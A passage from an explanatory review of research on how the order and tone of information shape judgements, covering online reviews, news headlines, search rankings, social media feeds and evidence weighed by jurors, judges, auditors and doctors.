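| Low | Began positively and stayed positive or became more so | Began negatively |

Cambridge Judge Business School's *How the structure of online reviews shapes their helpfulness* (2026), which presents this research to a general audience, states that the best reviews of low-rated products open constructively before introducing criticism, as does the paper's abstract. The detailed results don't support following a constructive opening with criticism. Among low-rated reviews, a positive opening went with more helpful votes if the tone then stayed the same or improved, and whether the tone rose or fell made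 no reliable difference in itself. Luan and Kim suggest that shops could prompt reviewers to put their points in the most helpful order, but for low-rated products, shops would need to test the order they recommend.

They also compare the most helpful structures with the most "prevalent" ones, and conclude that reviewers of average and low-rated products often write in a way that readers don't want. But their prevalent structure is the average trajectory of the reviews in a group. Reviews that rise steeply and others that fall slowly could average out to a gentle rise that few reviewers wrote.

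Helpfulness votes don't measure purchases, and a review of a bad toaster may get many votes because it stops people from buying it. Nobody assigned the review structures at random, so reviews that end in a different tone may also differ in what they describe. Luan and Kim call their study exploratory, and it can't confirm or overturn the experiments by Wang and colleagues, which measured attitudes and willingness to buy.

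Helpfulness also depends on the surrounding reviews. *Standing out from adjacent reviews* (2026) reports online experiments in which a review seemed less unique, and therefore less helpful, when its content resembled that of its neighbours on the page.

### One bad review at the start

A product's first review is, for a time, its only one. Park, Shin and Xie (2021), in *The Fateful First Consumer Review*, studied whether this gives it a lasting influence. Park had noticed that the same product could have many enthusiastic reviews at one shop and a few poor ones at another, a difference that the product's quality can't explain.

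The main comparison covered 177 models of vacuum cleaner that had at least one review at both Amazon and Best Buy on 6 January 2015. For each model, Park and colleagues recorded the price at each shop and the date, rating and text of every review. Products whose first review was positive later had higher average ratings and more reviews than those whose first review was negative. The gap in ratings was long-lasting, and the gap in the number of reviews grew with time. University of Florida's *Shopping online?* adds that the researchers also compared toasters and digital cameras, and that the first review could make a difference for up to three years.

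This happens because reviews and sales affect each other. People have to buy a product before they can review it, as Park points out in *The Dark-Side of User Reviews* (Darla Moore School of Business, 2018). A bad first review puts buyers off, so fewer people can write a better one. Bad first impressions of restaurants also persist because people don't go back, but here one customer's bad experience keeps other people away.

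Suppose 80% of buyers like a particular vacuum cleaner, and 1,000 people a month look at it in each of two shops. In one shop the first review is good and 3% of visitors buy it, while in the other the first review is bad and only 1.5% do. One buyer in ten writes a review. For simplicity, assume these sales rates stay constant.

| | Good first review | Bad first review |
|---|---|---|
| Further reviews after one month (on average) | 3 | 1.5 |
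| Share of all reviews that are favourable | 85% | 48% |
| Further reviews after a year | 36 | 18 |
| Share of all reviews that are favourable | 81% | 76% |

The gap in the number of reviews keeps growing, as Park and colleagues found, but the gap in ratings shrinks from 37 points to 5 within a year because the first review becomes one among many. For a product with a tenth as many visitors, the ratings gap would still be 33 points after a year. The loop can therefore keep ratings apart for longer when a product sells slowly than when it is popular.

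It also can't explain why later customers would be harder to please, since in the example 80% of them are satisfied at both shops. Yet according to the University of Florida, the first review influenced the tone of later reviews as well as their number. Later reviewers may have been influenced by earlier ones, or the two shops may have treated their customers differently. Comparing the same vacuum cleaner at Amazon and Best Buy removes differences in the product, but not in delivery, packaging or returns, which matter a good deal to reviewers. At the British retailer, customer service was the main topic of 57% of the negative reviews that shoppers saw. A shop that handles one model badly could get a poor first review and poor later ones for the same reason, even if no customer read the first.

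The estimate could also be lower than the true effect of a bad first review, because the sample includes only models that both shops still had reviews for in January 2015. If a bad first review led a shop to drop a model and delete its page before then, that model is missing from the sample.

Park and colleagues collected data on reviews and prices but not sales, so the first step of the loop needs other evidence. In the experiment with the British retailer's changing pages, a single negative review clearly reduced purchases. The American Marketing Association's *Why retailers should rethink their online review strategy* (2018) adds that people are more likely to buy a product with no reviews than one with bad reviews. A bad first review can therefore make a product sell worse than it did with no reviews.

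All of this can happen even if shoppers give the first review no more weight than the others. On a site that lists the newest reviews first and displays five at a time, the first review disappears from the main page as soon as five more arrive. New visitors are then less likely to read it than any other review. Any influence it still has comes from customers who decided not to buy because of it when it was the only review, and so never wrote reviews of their own.

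A shop could test whether a bad first review does harm because it stands alone. The American Marketing Association suggests that retailers might choose not to show reviews while a product has only a few. A shop could do this for a random half of its new products, publishing each product's first ten reviews together. Among those products, a bad first review should do no more harm than a bad tenth one. If those with a bad first review still did worse, the more likely cause would be the product or how the shop handled it.

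## Do the order and tone of news feeds and search results change beliefs?

A search page or a news feed affects people in stages. They have to see an item, they usually have to open it, and only then can its contents change their minds. For a single item, roughly,

effect on belief = chance of seeing it × chance of opening it once seen × change in belief once opened

Position weight and the negativity effect concern only the change in belief. Extra clicks on a gloomy headline are evidence about what people open, and moving a link to the second page of results mainly reduces how many people see it. The formula is a simplification, since people also learn from headlines and snippets without opening anything.

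### Negative words in headlines

Upworthy, an American website known for its "click-bait", tested headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same story. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained the results of 22,743 of these tests, run between 2013 and 2015, and kept the 12,448 that compared at least two different headlines. Those headlines had appeared more than 205 million times and received about 2.8 million clicks.

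In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so an extra negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared.

Because the tests compared headlines for the same story, the effect can't come from bad events being more newsworthy. But Upworthy's editors wrote whole new headlines instead of adding one word, so the negative ones may also have been more intriguing. Two headlines for one story each had a single negative word, yet their click rates were 1.10% and 0.66%, a far larger difference than one negative word makes on average. The dictionary used to classify words was also crude, and counted "kind" in "kind of important" as positive. But random errors like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is, and two other dictionaries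 gave similar results.

Robertson and colleagues found that words expressing fear slightly reduced clicks and words expressing sadness slightly increased them, while the result for anger was inconclusive. They had expected fear and anger to attract readers, because both emotions can warn of a threat. The findings make it harder to argue that people open bad news mainly to learn about danger. Rarity doesn't explain the appeal of negative words well either, at least within Upworthy, where 2.62% of the words in headlines were negative and 2.83% were positive. The small surplus of positive words fits what *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023) calls the "Pollyanna hypothesis", that people tend to use positive language.

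Clicks can also affect what other people see. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) describes how newsrooms have long given negative events the most prominent places, and argues that ranking algorithms now do the same and often go further. Readers add to this by sharing negative articles more on social media (*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, 2024). People may therefore form a darker picture of the world even if they give good and bad stories equal weight. Upworthy's records can't show whether this happens, because they contain clicks but no opinions.

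### Bodily reactions to the news

In 2019 Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir published a study of 1,156 people in 17 countries, who watched seven video news stories while sensors recorded their pulse and skin conductance. Skin conducts electricity better when people are aroused. The study measured arousal and attention, not beliefs. It also didn't measure which stories people open, because the participants didn't choose what they watched.

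On average, people reacted more strongly to negative stories. But University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that the difference varied greatly between individuals, and that the effect on skin conductance was statistically significant in nine of the 17 countries. Samples averaged only 68 people per country, so the other eight results are weak evidence that countries really differ. The variation between individuals is more relevant to whether audiences simply want bad news. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that bodily measurements might not match how engaged people say they are.

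In a Dutch replication, *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) showed 97 people four of the original videos. The negative ones were about a fire in a Peruvian town and food shortages in Niger, and the positive ones were about gorillas released into the wild and an 11-year-old film-maker. Participants rated the positive videos as more arousing (6.45 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.76 for the negative ones), but their ratings had almost no correlation with their skin conductance.

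The effect of negativity on skin conductance was less than half the original estimate and not statistically significant. The confidence interval included both zero and the original estimate, so the replication neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier study. Its subtitle, which states that negative news increases arousal, is too strong. The evidence that negative news is unpleasant was better. Participants rated it unpleasant, and the muscle that draws the eyebrows together was more active, although the planned test of muscle activity narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054) and only a simpler, unplanned test was significant.

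Neither study matched the good and bad stories for strength. A fire that destroys a town is probably much worse than the release of some gorillas is good, so even a large and reliable difference in arousal would not establish a negativity effect.

Bad news can also upset people without changing their later decisions. In the second study of *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion* (2025), 229 people watched either a negative or a neutral news video. Negative feelings rose from 13.4 to 18.9 in the negative-video group and stayed at about 13 in the neutral group. Yet the negative video did not make people more reluctant to take risks or to bet on unknown odds. These results concern preferences, so they don't show whether the video changed beliefs about the subject of the news.

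### Search rankings and undecided voters

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and stated a preference, then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and stated their preference again. Everyone had access to the same 30 results, but some people saw pages favouring a particular candidate first, while a control group saw a mixed order. Most of the Americans knew little about the candidates, who were from an Australian election, but the Indian voters were in the middle of a real campaign.

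Preferences moved towards the candidate whom the top results favoured. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), a close replication by Epstein's group, reports a shift of up to 80% in some demographic groups. This is the percentage increase in the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate, not a change in percentage points. If 50 out of 100 people preferred that candidate before the search, a shift of 80% means that 90 did afterwards.

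Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect people. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who noticed it shifted further, on average, than the rest. The replication paper suggests that people may trust computers too much. A simpler possible explanation is that people who open many results read more one-sided material and also have more chances to notice that the results all lean the same way.

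Other researchers have since found similar shifts with search results about medical treatments and vaccination. Epstein's group has also studied stronger forms of this influence. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) reports that opinions shift further when people encounter similarly biased content several times. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) tested biased answers in a box on the search page and spoken answers from a simulated voice assistant. People get a direct answer without opening a page, so almost everyone who asks the question receives it.

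The original search experiments showed the same 30 results in different orders, much like a reversal design. But people who search choose what to read, mostly from the top, whereas everyone in the trait-list experiments heard every word. Two groups given the same 30 links can therefore read quite different evidence, just as shoppers may not read the reviews further down a page.

### When the first page is balanced

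In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate two explanations for earlier findings. They point out that in earlier studies one side had a majority on the first page of results. People might have moved towards that side because they saw more of it (an exposure effect) or because they gave the top results more weight (an order effect). They take this distinction from Azzopardi, whose review covers more than thirty studies of cognitive biases in search.

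The experiment had 364 participants with mild opinions on a question such as whether zoos should exist. Each person saw one page of ten search results, five on each side, and had to spend at least two minutes on it. The most one-sided order put all five results for one side above all five for the other, while the least one-sided order mixed the two sides.

After the search, 70% of participants had changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale. The average change was 1.06 points, and it did not differ reliably between the orders. Draws and colleagues conclude that order effects may not have caused the shifts in earlier studies. In an exploratory analysis, they found some support for an exposure effect, in which people adopt the majority view among the results they examine.

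The study's main test can't support the conclusion about order, because it measured how far opinions moved but not in which direction. Suppose a mixed page moves half of its readers one point towards supporting zoos and the other half one point away, while a page with the pro-zoo results on top moves everyone one point towards supporting them. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, even though the order changed the direction for half of the readers. A better test would count only movement towards the side at the top.

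Draws and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a moderate effect, so the experiment could also have missed a small one, like the effect of the order of patient reviews on the mock doctor's page. And 209 of the 364 participants answered the same question, whether obesity is a disease, so the results provide little evidence about other topics.

A balanced page of results also doesn't ensure that people read balanced evidence. Participants opened 2.34 results on average. About 55% opened the top result, but only about 15% opened any given result from sixth place down. Each person therefore opened an average of about 0.75 pages from the lower five results and about 1.6 from the upper five. In the most one-sided order, where the upper five all supported the same side, about two thirds of the pages opened must have supported that side. Even a clear shift towards that side would not have shown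 that earlier pages weigh more, because people also opened more pages that supported it.

To isolate how a page's position affects the weight people give it, researchers would have to make everyone read the same pages in full, in an assigned order, which would make the task less like a real search. A company or regulator concerned about biased rankings may find it more useful to know the combined effect of position on clicks and beliefs.

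### Health searches

Lau and Coiera (2007) studied how much the documents people opened during a search influenced their later answers to health questions. Among the 227 students, documents opened first or last had more influence than those in between. The 75 clinicians showed no reliable order effect.

The weakness of this evidence is that people chose which documents to open and when. They may have started with the one that looked most trustworthy and stopped when they found one that settled the question. In that case, it would be reasonable for the first and last documents to influence them more.

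Lau and Coiera later tested whether a different search interface could remove the order effect. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, describe the three versions they compared:

| Interface | Order effect |
|---|---|
| Standard search | Present |
| Readers mark each document as for, against or neutral | Present |
| The system reshuffles some of the documents | Absent |

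The order effect persisted when people marked which side each document supported, so they probably hadn't just overlooked some of the evidence. Reshuffling the documents removed the effect. The new order was meant to create an order effect in the opposite direction, so the two may have cancelled out without people weighing the documents equally. That may be enough for a search engine that only needs to prevent a lopsided result, but the same people would presumably show the original effect again on an ordinary search page.

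### Hostile posts in a feed

Experiments that change social media feeds have had mixed results. Showing people more posts from the other political side reduced polarisation in one experiment and increased it in another. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed around the 2020 American election, they found no effect on polarisation. Such changes affect many kinds of post at once, so helpful and harmful effects could offset each other.

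In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead moved only hostile political posts. A large language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had introduced this ranking method, which reduced hostility between parties in a laboratory test with a fixed feed.

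The new study ran two experiments on people's own feeds on X, formerly Twitter. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and regularly saw political posts there. A browser extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for seven days, except in each experiment's control group. In one experiment it pushed all hostile posts far down the feed. In the other it inserted hostile posts collected from other participants' feeds. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party from 0 to 100, in surveys within the feed and again the day after the experiment ended.

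| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts moved down (727 people) | Hostile posts added (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, during the experiment | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth, the day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, during the experiment (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, during the experiment (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in warmth are small, and the estimates for the following day were only just statistically significant (p = 0.035 and 0.036). Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But they didn't test whether the effect lasts beyond the following day, so the effect of a week of reranking may be short-lived.

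They also suggest that the effects on anger and sadness were short-lived, because they found none in the final survey. But that survey might have missed a small lasting effect. It asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, on a five-point scale, so people who had been slightly angrier all week might still have picked the same answer as the control group.

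Most participants didn't notice a change to their feeds, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers. The random assignment therefore gives good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. It doesn't show that a post has more influence when it comes earlier in the feed, because posts that moved far down mostly went unseen, and the added posts had not been in those people's feeds at all. Removing 91% of hostile posts had about the same effect as adding 23%, so the effect didn't grow in proportion to the number of posts. The added posts may have been more provocative than the usual ones, or the difference may be chance, since both estimates are imprecise.

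The experiment also doesn't measure a negativity effect, because Piccardi and colleagues didn't compare hostile posts with equally friendly ones. It measured warmth towards a party, which is a feeling rather than a belief about facts. Hostile posts didn't attract more engagement than other political posts, and reranking had no detectable effect on how much time people spent on X. So Upworthy readers' preference for negative headlines doesn't extend to all negative content or every kind of response.

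To test whether a post's position in a feed affects its influence, an experiment would use the same posts and reorder only those near the top, where people see nearly all of them. It could, for example, swap a hostile post in second place with a friendly one in sixth, and include only people who scroll past both. The sample would need to be much larger than 1,256 people, because even removing nearly all hostile posts for a week raised warmth by only about two points.

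## Are jurors, auditors, doctors and researchers affected, and what reduces the effects?

Unlike people scrolling through a feed, jurors and auditors are supposed to consider every item of evidence, so an order effect in their judgements is harder to attribute to skipped evidence. The law also fixes part of the order in trials. In English criminal trials the defence may speak last before the verdict, while in American federal trials the prosecution gets a final reply to the defence. German law gives the defendant the last word.

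### Mock jurors

Qiao and Lagnado loosely based their mock criminal case, described earlier, on the case of Sally Clark, a mother whose murder convictions an English court overturned in 2003. People who judged each of the eight pieces of evidence in turn showed a recency effect of 19 points in the probability of guilt, and their verdicts also showed a recency effect. Among people who read each side's evidence as a block, order made no reliable difference to the probability of guilt or the verdict.

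The belief-adjustment model predicts recency under both procedures, because people who face evidence as complex as a criminal case should update their beliefs as they go, even if nobody asks them to. Qiao and Lagnado's result suggests that they don't always do this. The researchers concede that the case may have been too simple to make people update this way, although it counts as complex by the model's criteria.

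In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and then read the second side's as a block. They put the probability of guilt at 61% when the prosecution came second and 55% when the defence did, but the difference was not reliable. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency arises when people process the latest evidence piece by piece. However, a moderate effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency.

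Participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. The researchers used these estimates and each person's previous judgement to calculate what the next judgement should be under Bayes' rule. People who judged piece by piece stayed close to the calculation at every stage, although their final judgements depended on order. This could happen if order changed how strong the evidence seemed, or if small departures from the rule added up. People who read the evidence in blocks departed further from the calculation. When the defence evidence came second, they put the probability of guilt at 50%, while their own estimates implied 63%. So a procedure can remove an order effect without bringing people closer to Bayes' rule.

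### Jurors as storytellers

Qiao and Lagnado suggest that the people who read whole blocks may have turned them into a story. According to the *story model*, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, jurors use the evidence to build an account of what happened, rather than keeping a running score of guilt. They then choose the verdict that best matches their account from the options the judge has explained. They are more confident in a story if it accounts for most of the evidence (coverage), makes sense as a whole (coherence) and has no equally good alternative (uniqueness).

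Suppose one witness saw the accused near a safe at the time of a theft, and another saw him across town shortly afterwards. A juror who keeps a running estimate of the probability of guilt raises it after hearing the first witness and lowers it after the second. A juror who builds a story asks whether the accused could have crossed town in time, and the order of the witnesses makes little difference.

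The order of evidence can still matter if it makes it harder for jurors to build a story. Pennington and Hastie found that mock jurors reached stronger and more confident conclusions when the evidence was arranged in the order of events than when it was arranged by legal issue. Qiao and Lagnado did not check in either of their experiments whether participants had built a story, so the story model is only one possible explanation of their results.

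Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, found recency even when mock jurors gave only a final judgement. In the second of their two experiments, 332 people read twelve pieces of evidence about an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. They saw each piece once and could not go back. About half also said partway through which verdict they were leaning towards. The published regressions imply these averages for those who did not:

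| Order of the evidence | Estimated probability of guilt | Share who convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exonerating last | 54% | 28% |
| Mixed | 65% | 41% |
| Exonerating first, incriminating last | 69% | 55% |

The first and last rows differ by 15 points for the probability of guilt and 27 points for convictions. Qiao and Lagnado's participants could look at one side's evidence all at once, while participants in this study had to remember what they had already read. That may be why a single final judgement didn't prevent recency here.

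Engel and colleagues also tested whether jurors reinterpret the evidence to fit their verdict, as the story model and related theories suggest. Before the case, participants rated similar evidence in everyday settings. For example, they rated how strongly an eyewitness's confidence indicated that a particular person had brought a colleague flowers. After the verdict, they rated the evidence in the case itself. Their ratings had moved towards the verdict by about half a point on an 11-point scale. The shift was much the same whatever order the evidence was presented in, so it can't easily explain the recency effect.

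The researchers reassure courts that jurors who form a view halfway through will "correct" for it, but this correction is the recency effect itself. Stating a leaning made no reliable difference to the order effect. However, about 60% of people who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards guilt, and the other side's evidence then unsurprisingly changed some minds. On average, those who saw the incriminating evidence first finished with a lower estimate of guilt than people who had seen the evidence mixed.

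### Probabilities, verdicts and strong evidence

The order of evidence can change how likely guilt seems without changing the verdict. *Law and order effects* (2022) gave 407 law students a murder case with incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. The researchers expected primacy but found recency in the students' ratings of guilt. Conviction rates did not depend on order. In their first experiment, Engel and colleagues also found a reliable order effect on probabilities of guilt but not on verdicts.

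A yes-or-no verdict is a less sensitive measure than an estimate of the probability of guilt, because it changes only when the estimate crosses the juror's threshold for conviction. If jurors convict only above 90%, a rise from 50% to 65% changes no verdicts, but a rise from 85% to 95% changes them all. An order effect is therefore more likely to change the verdict in a close case than in a weak one.

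The strength of the last piece of evidence matters, as well as the side it supports. In *The effect of evidence order on jurors’ verdicts* (2021), participants read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. They returned more guilty verdicts when a strong piece came last. This effect remained when the researchers changed which kinds of evidence were strong, with DNA evidence weak in one version and strong in another. Another study, with a different trial and six pieces of evidence, also found a recency effect and no primacy effect.

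If the weak pieces of evidence also pointed towards guilt, this is another order effect that the belief-adjustment model doesn't predict when all the evidence supports the same side. It would make sense if jurors averaged the evidence, because a weak final item would then lower an opinion that strong items had raised.

Older mock-jury experiments had less consistent results. Engel and colleagues list several from the 1960s to the 1980s that found primacy and others that found recency. In one of the primacy studies, an early opening statement helped the defence. The more recent studies described here mostly found recency, but their participants could not discuss the evidence with other jurors. Qiao and Lagnado's experiment took nine minutes and Engel and colleagues' first one took 45 minutes, whereas a trial can last for weeks.

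### Judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) tested 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Participants read summaries of six real criminal cases, each with an incriminating and an exonerating part, and rated guilt from 1 to 10. For half of the cases, they also gave a preliminary rating after the first part.

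All four groups rated guilt higher when the incriminating part came last. The gap between the two orders was 21% of the full scale for laypeople, 14% for judges, 12% for prosecutors and 8% for attorneys. Wojciechowski and colleagues report no reliable difference between the groups (p = 0.073). However, there were few prosecutors and attorneys, and the professionals' average gap was only a little over half that of laypeople, so this result doesn't show that the groups are equally affected.

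Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, break down the same human ratings by procedure:

| | One rating at the end | Preliminary and final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exonerating part last | 4.54 | 4.00 |
| Incriminating part last | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| Difference | 0.84 | 1.77 |

The two GPT models they tested on these cases also showed recency, less strongly in the newer one.

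Giving a preliminary rating roughly doubled the order effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues had predicted this from a model based on quantum probability, in which answering a question changes the state of mind that produced the answer. Other theories also predict that people react more strongly to new evidence after stating an opinion, so the result doesn't favour this model over them. It suggests that a judge who has to assess a case provisionally may give more weight to the evidence that follows.

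In Engel and colleagues' study, by contrast, the order effect on the probability of guilt was, if anything, slightly smaller among people who had stated a leaning, and the data make a doubling unlikely. This may be because a non-binding choice between guilty and not guilty commits people less than a numerical rating does, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The Polish participants read the cases in their own time, usually at home, so nobody could check that they followed the instructions. A supervised follow-up with psychology students found recency again. The lawyers came from the first researcher's professional network, which may limit how far the results apply to others.

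### Auditors

An auditor often has to make a *going-concern* judgement about whether a struggling company can stay in business for another year. The evidence is usually mixed and arrives over time. For example, the auditor may learn of a lost customer one day and a new loan the next.

*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) reports four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. Order made no significant difference when the evidence was all favourable or all unfavourable. With two conflicting pieces, auditors showed recency if they made a judgement after each piece, but not if they made only one at the end. With four pieces, they showed recency under both procedures.

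These results fit the belief-adjustment model if four pieces of audit evidence are complex and two are not. But researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity in advance, which makes the model even harder to test. The same evidence could be simple for an auditor and complex for a business student.

Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, ran two experiments with 253 auditors from a large firm in Germany, using a case based on a real audit of a company in financial trouble. In the first experiment, 161 auditors estimated the company's chance of survival, then revised their estimate after each of four pieces of news, two good and two bad. Estimates rose by 8.4 percentage points when the good news came last and fell by 4.0 when the bad news came last, a difference of 12.4 points.

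The second experiment gave 92 auditors eight longer pieces of evidence and asked for only one further judgement, at the end. Estimates rose by 0.8 points when the good news came last and fell by 10.9 when the bad news did, so the two orders still differed by 11.7 points. Waiting until the end to revise their estimates therefore gave these auditors little or no protection against the effect of order.

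In both experiments, auditors rated the bad news as more relevant than the good news (5.2 compared with 4.9 in the first, and 5.3 compared with 4.8 in the second). Koch and colleagues take this as a sign that auditors are more sensitive to negative evidence, but an auditor can consider bad news more relevant without giving it more weight in the final judgement. The revisions in the first experiment don't support their reading either. Averaged over the two orders, the good news raised estimates by roughly 24 points and the bad news lowered them by roughly 22. Estimates fell overall in the second experiment, but the researchers hadn't matched the good and bad news for strength.

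### Doctors

For *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (1998), Bergus, Chapman and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 400 randomly chosen family physicians and got 315 usable replies. The questionnaire described a young woman with painful urination and asked how likely she was to have a urinary tract infection. One group read the history and physical examination first, and the other group read them after the rest of the clinical information, which included laboratory results.

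Both groups initially estimated about 67%, when they knew only her main complaint. Bergus and colleagues report final estimates of 50.9% when the history and examination came first and 59.1% when they came last. The odds for the second estimate are about 1.4 times those for the first, so changing the order had the same effect as adding a weak piece of evidence for an infection. A doctor who would treat her at 55% would do so only if the history and examination came last.

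The doctors also judged the history and examination to be stronger evidence when these came last. In an earlier study, *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues similarly found that family physicians thought a patient's past medical history much less significant if they read it at the start. In practice, doctors usually take the history first and get the test results later, so recency would favour the tests.

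Wojciechowski and colleagues mention that Heard, Rakow and Foulsham failed in 2018 to replicate a later study by Bergus. That study was about the risks and benefits of treatment as presented to patients, so the failure casts only indirect doubt on the findings about doctors' diagnoses. Heard and colleagues suggested that the later study may have found a recency effect partly because it asked people for an initial judgement.

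### Politicians and intelligence analysts

Lerusse (2024), in *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians*, found no order effect among elected local politicians in Belgium. The politicians read six indicators of how a town's primary schools were performing, each on its own page, and rated from 0 to 100 how necessary it was to prioritise improving the schools. Poor reading results came first and good writing results fifth, or the other way round. The other four indicators were neutral.

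The 700 politicians who didn't have to justify their answer gave an average rating of 61.2 when the bad result came first and 62.7 when the good one did. The sample was large enough for the confidence interval to exclude a primacy effect of more than about 1.5 points and a recency effect of more than about 4.5, which makes this null result more informative than most.

The pocket-computer experiment by Bond and colleagues had a similar design, with the first and fifth pages swapped, and found clear primacy. Its participants rated every page and said which way they were leaning, while the politicians gave a single rating at the end. The neutral sixth page may also have hidden some recency, if extra weight goes only to the last item.

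In a meta-analysis comparing intelligence scenarios with other tasks, *Predicting Serial Position Effects* finds no compelling evidence that order affects intelligence analysis differently. It concludes that the amount of information, reliance on memory and accountability probably matter, and its results undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. Someone designing a procedure for analysts would therefore do better to consider these conditions than to assume that analysts are immune to order effects.

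### Researchers and failed replications

*Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* tested whether people cling to the result of a small initial study after a larger one contradicts it. In this preregistered experiment with undergraduates and academics, the experimenters expected primacy, but both groups gave more weight to the result they saw last.

An unfavourable result reduced trust in an effect more when it came second, as a failed replication, than when it came first, as a failed initial experiment, so order and valence acted together. People may also have been responding to the word "replication", since a study designed to check an earlier claim can seem a more serious test than a first attempt.

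Participants were judging someone else's research, with nothing of their own at stake, so the finding doesn't show that scientists readily give up their own theories. A researcher who has spent years on an effect may react differently to a failed replication.

### Does it help to wait until the end?

The simplest remedy is to withhold judgement until all the evidence is in. It has worked in some experiments and failed in others:

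| Evidence | Order effect without a judgement after every item |
|---|---|
| Two audit items (Tubbs and colleagues, 1990) | None detected |
| Four audit items (Tubbs and colleagues, 1990) | Recency |
| Eight long audit items (Koch and colleagues) | Recency of 11.7 points |
| Twelve items about a theft (Engel and colleagues) | Recency of 15 points |
| Two-part case summaries (Wojciechowski and colleagues) | Recency of 0.84 on a scale from 1 to 10 |
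| Two blocks of four items (Qiao and Lagnado) | None detected |

Koch and colleagues also cite a 1993 experiment by Jane Kennedy, in which auditors read eight items averaging 13 words and showed no recency. The eight items in Koch and colleagues' own experiment averaged 73 words. Short items are easier to keep in mind together, so waiting may help only when people can consider all the evidence at once. The number of items alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Qiao and Lagnado's participants also had eight.

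Waiting may still be worthwhile where it doesn't remove the effect, as the Polish case summaries suggest. A court or an audit firm could also let people see the evidence side by side before they decide. In 2002 Robert Ashton and Jane Kennedy reported that self-review, in which auditors go back over the evidence themselves, eliminated recency in going-concern judgements. Self-review therefore has more direct support than most of the other remedies, although the support comes from one type of decision.

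### Accountability and effort

People may weigh evidence more evenly if they have to explain their decision. As Lerusse recounts, Philip Tetlock found in 1983 that accountability removed a primacy effect when people knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify themselves, but not when they learned this afterwards. This suggests that accountability changes how people take in evidence but can't repair an impression they have already formed.

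It is less clear that accountability reduces recency, the more common problem among professionals. Koch and colleagues cite Kennedy's work as support, along with a 1996 study in which auditors had to document their reasoning. But Kennedy's auditors showed no recency in the first place, so that experiment can't show that accountability reduces it in auditors.

To test accountability, Lerusse told some of the Belgian politicians at the start that they would have to justify their answer. They spent 48 seconds on the evidence, compared with 40 seconds for the rest, but their decisions were no different. There was no order effect to remove, so this is little evidence of whether accountability reduces such effects. Politicians who had to write a justification were also more likely to abandon the survey, so the extra reading time may be partly due to differences in who stayed. Lerusse also cites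 earlier research in which having to justify a decision made politicians more likely to interpret evidence to suit their existing views.

The evidence on effort itself is mostly correlational. Koch and colleagues measured *trait scepticism*, a lasting tendency to question claims, look for more information and put off judgement. In their first experiment, the order effect was 16.5 points among auditors who scored lower on the evidence-related parts of the scale, and 7.6 points among those who scored higher. The statistical test was inconclusive (p = 0.087), and scepticism as a whole was not reliably linked to recency.

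In their second experiment, more sceptical auditors reported thinking harder, and those who reported thinking harder tended to show less recency. The link between effort and recency was also inconclusive (p = 0.092), and the measure of effort was two questions that auditors answered about themselves afterwards. This doesn't show that making auditors try harder would reduce the effect. Choosing sceptical auditors might help, but the benefit could come from some other quality that goes with scepticism.

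A related remedy is to make people list reasons on both sides. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tried this with 239 professional and 372 lay judges at Swedish courts, who assessed how relevant an eyewitness's previous conviction was to his credibility. Only the professionals improved, and the improvement was small. The experiment concerned a different bias, so this remains a proposed remedy for order effects.

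### Experience and training

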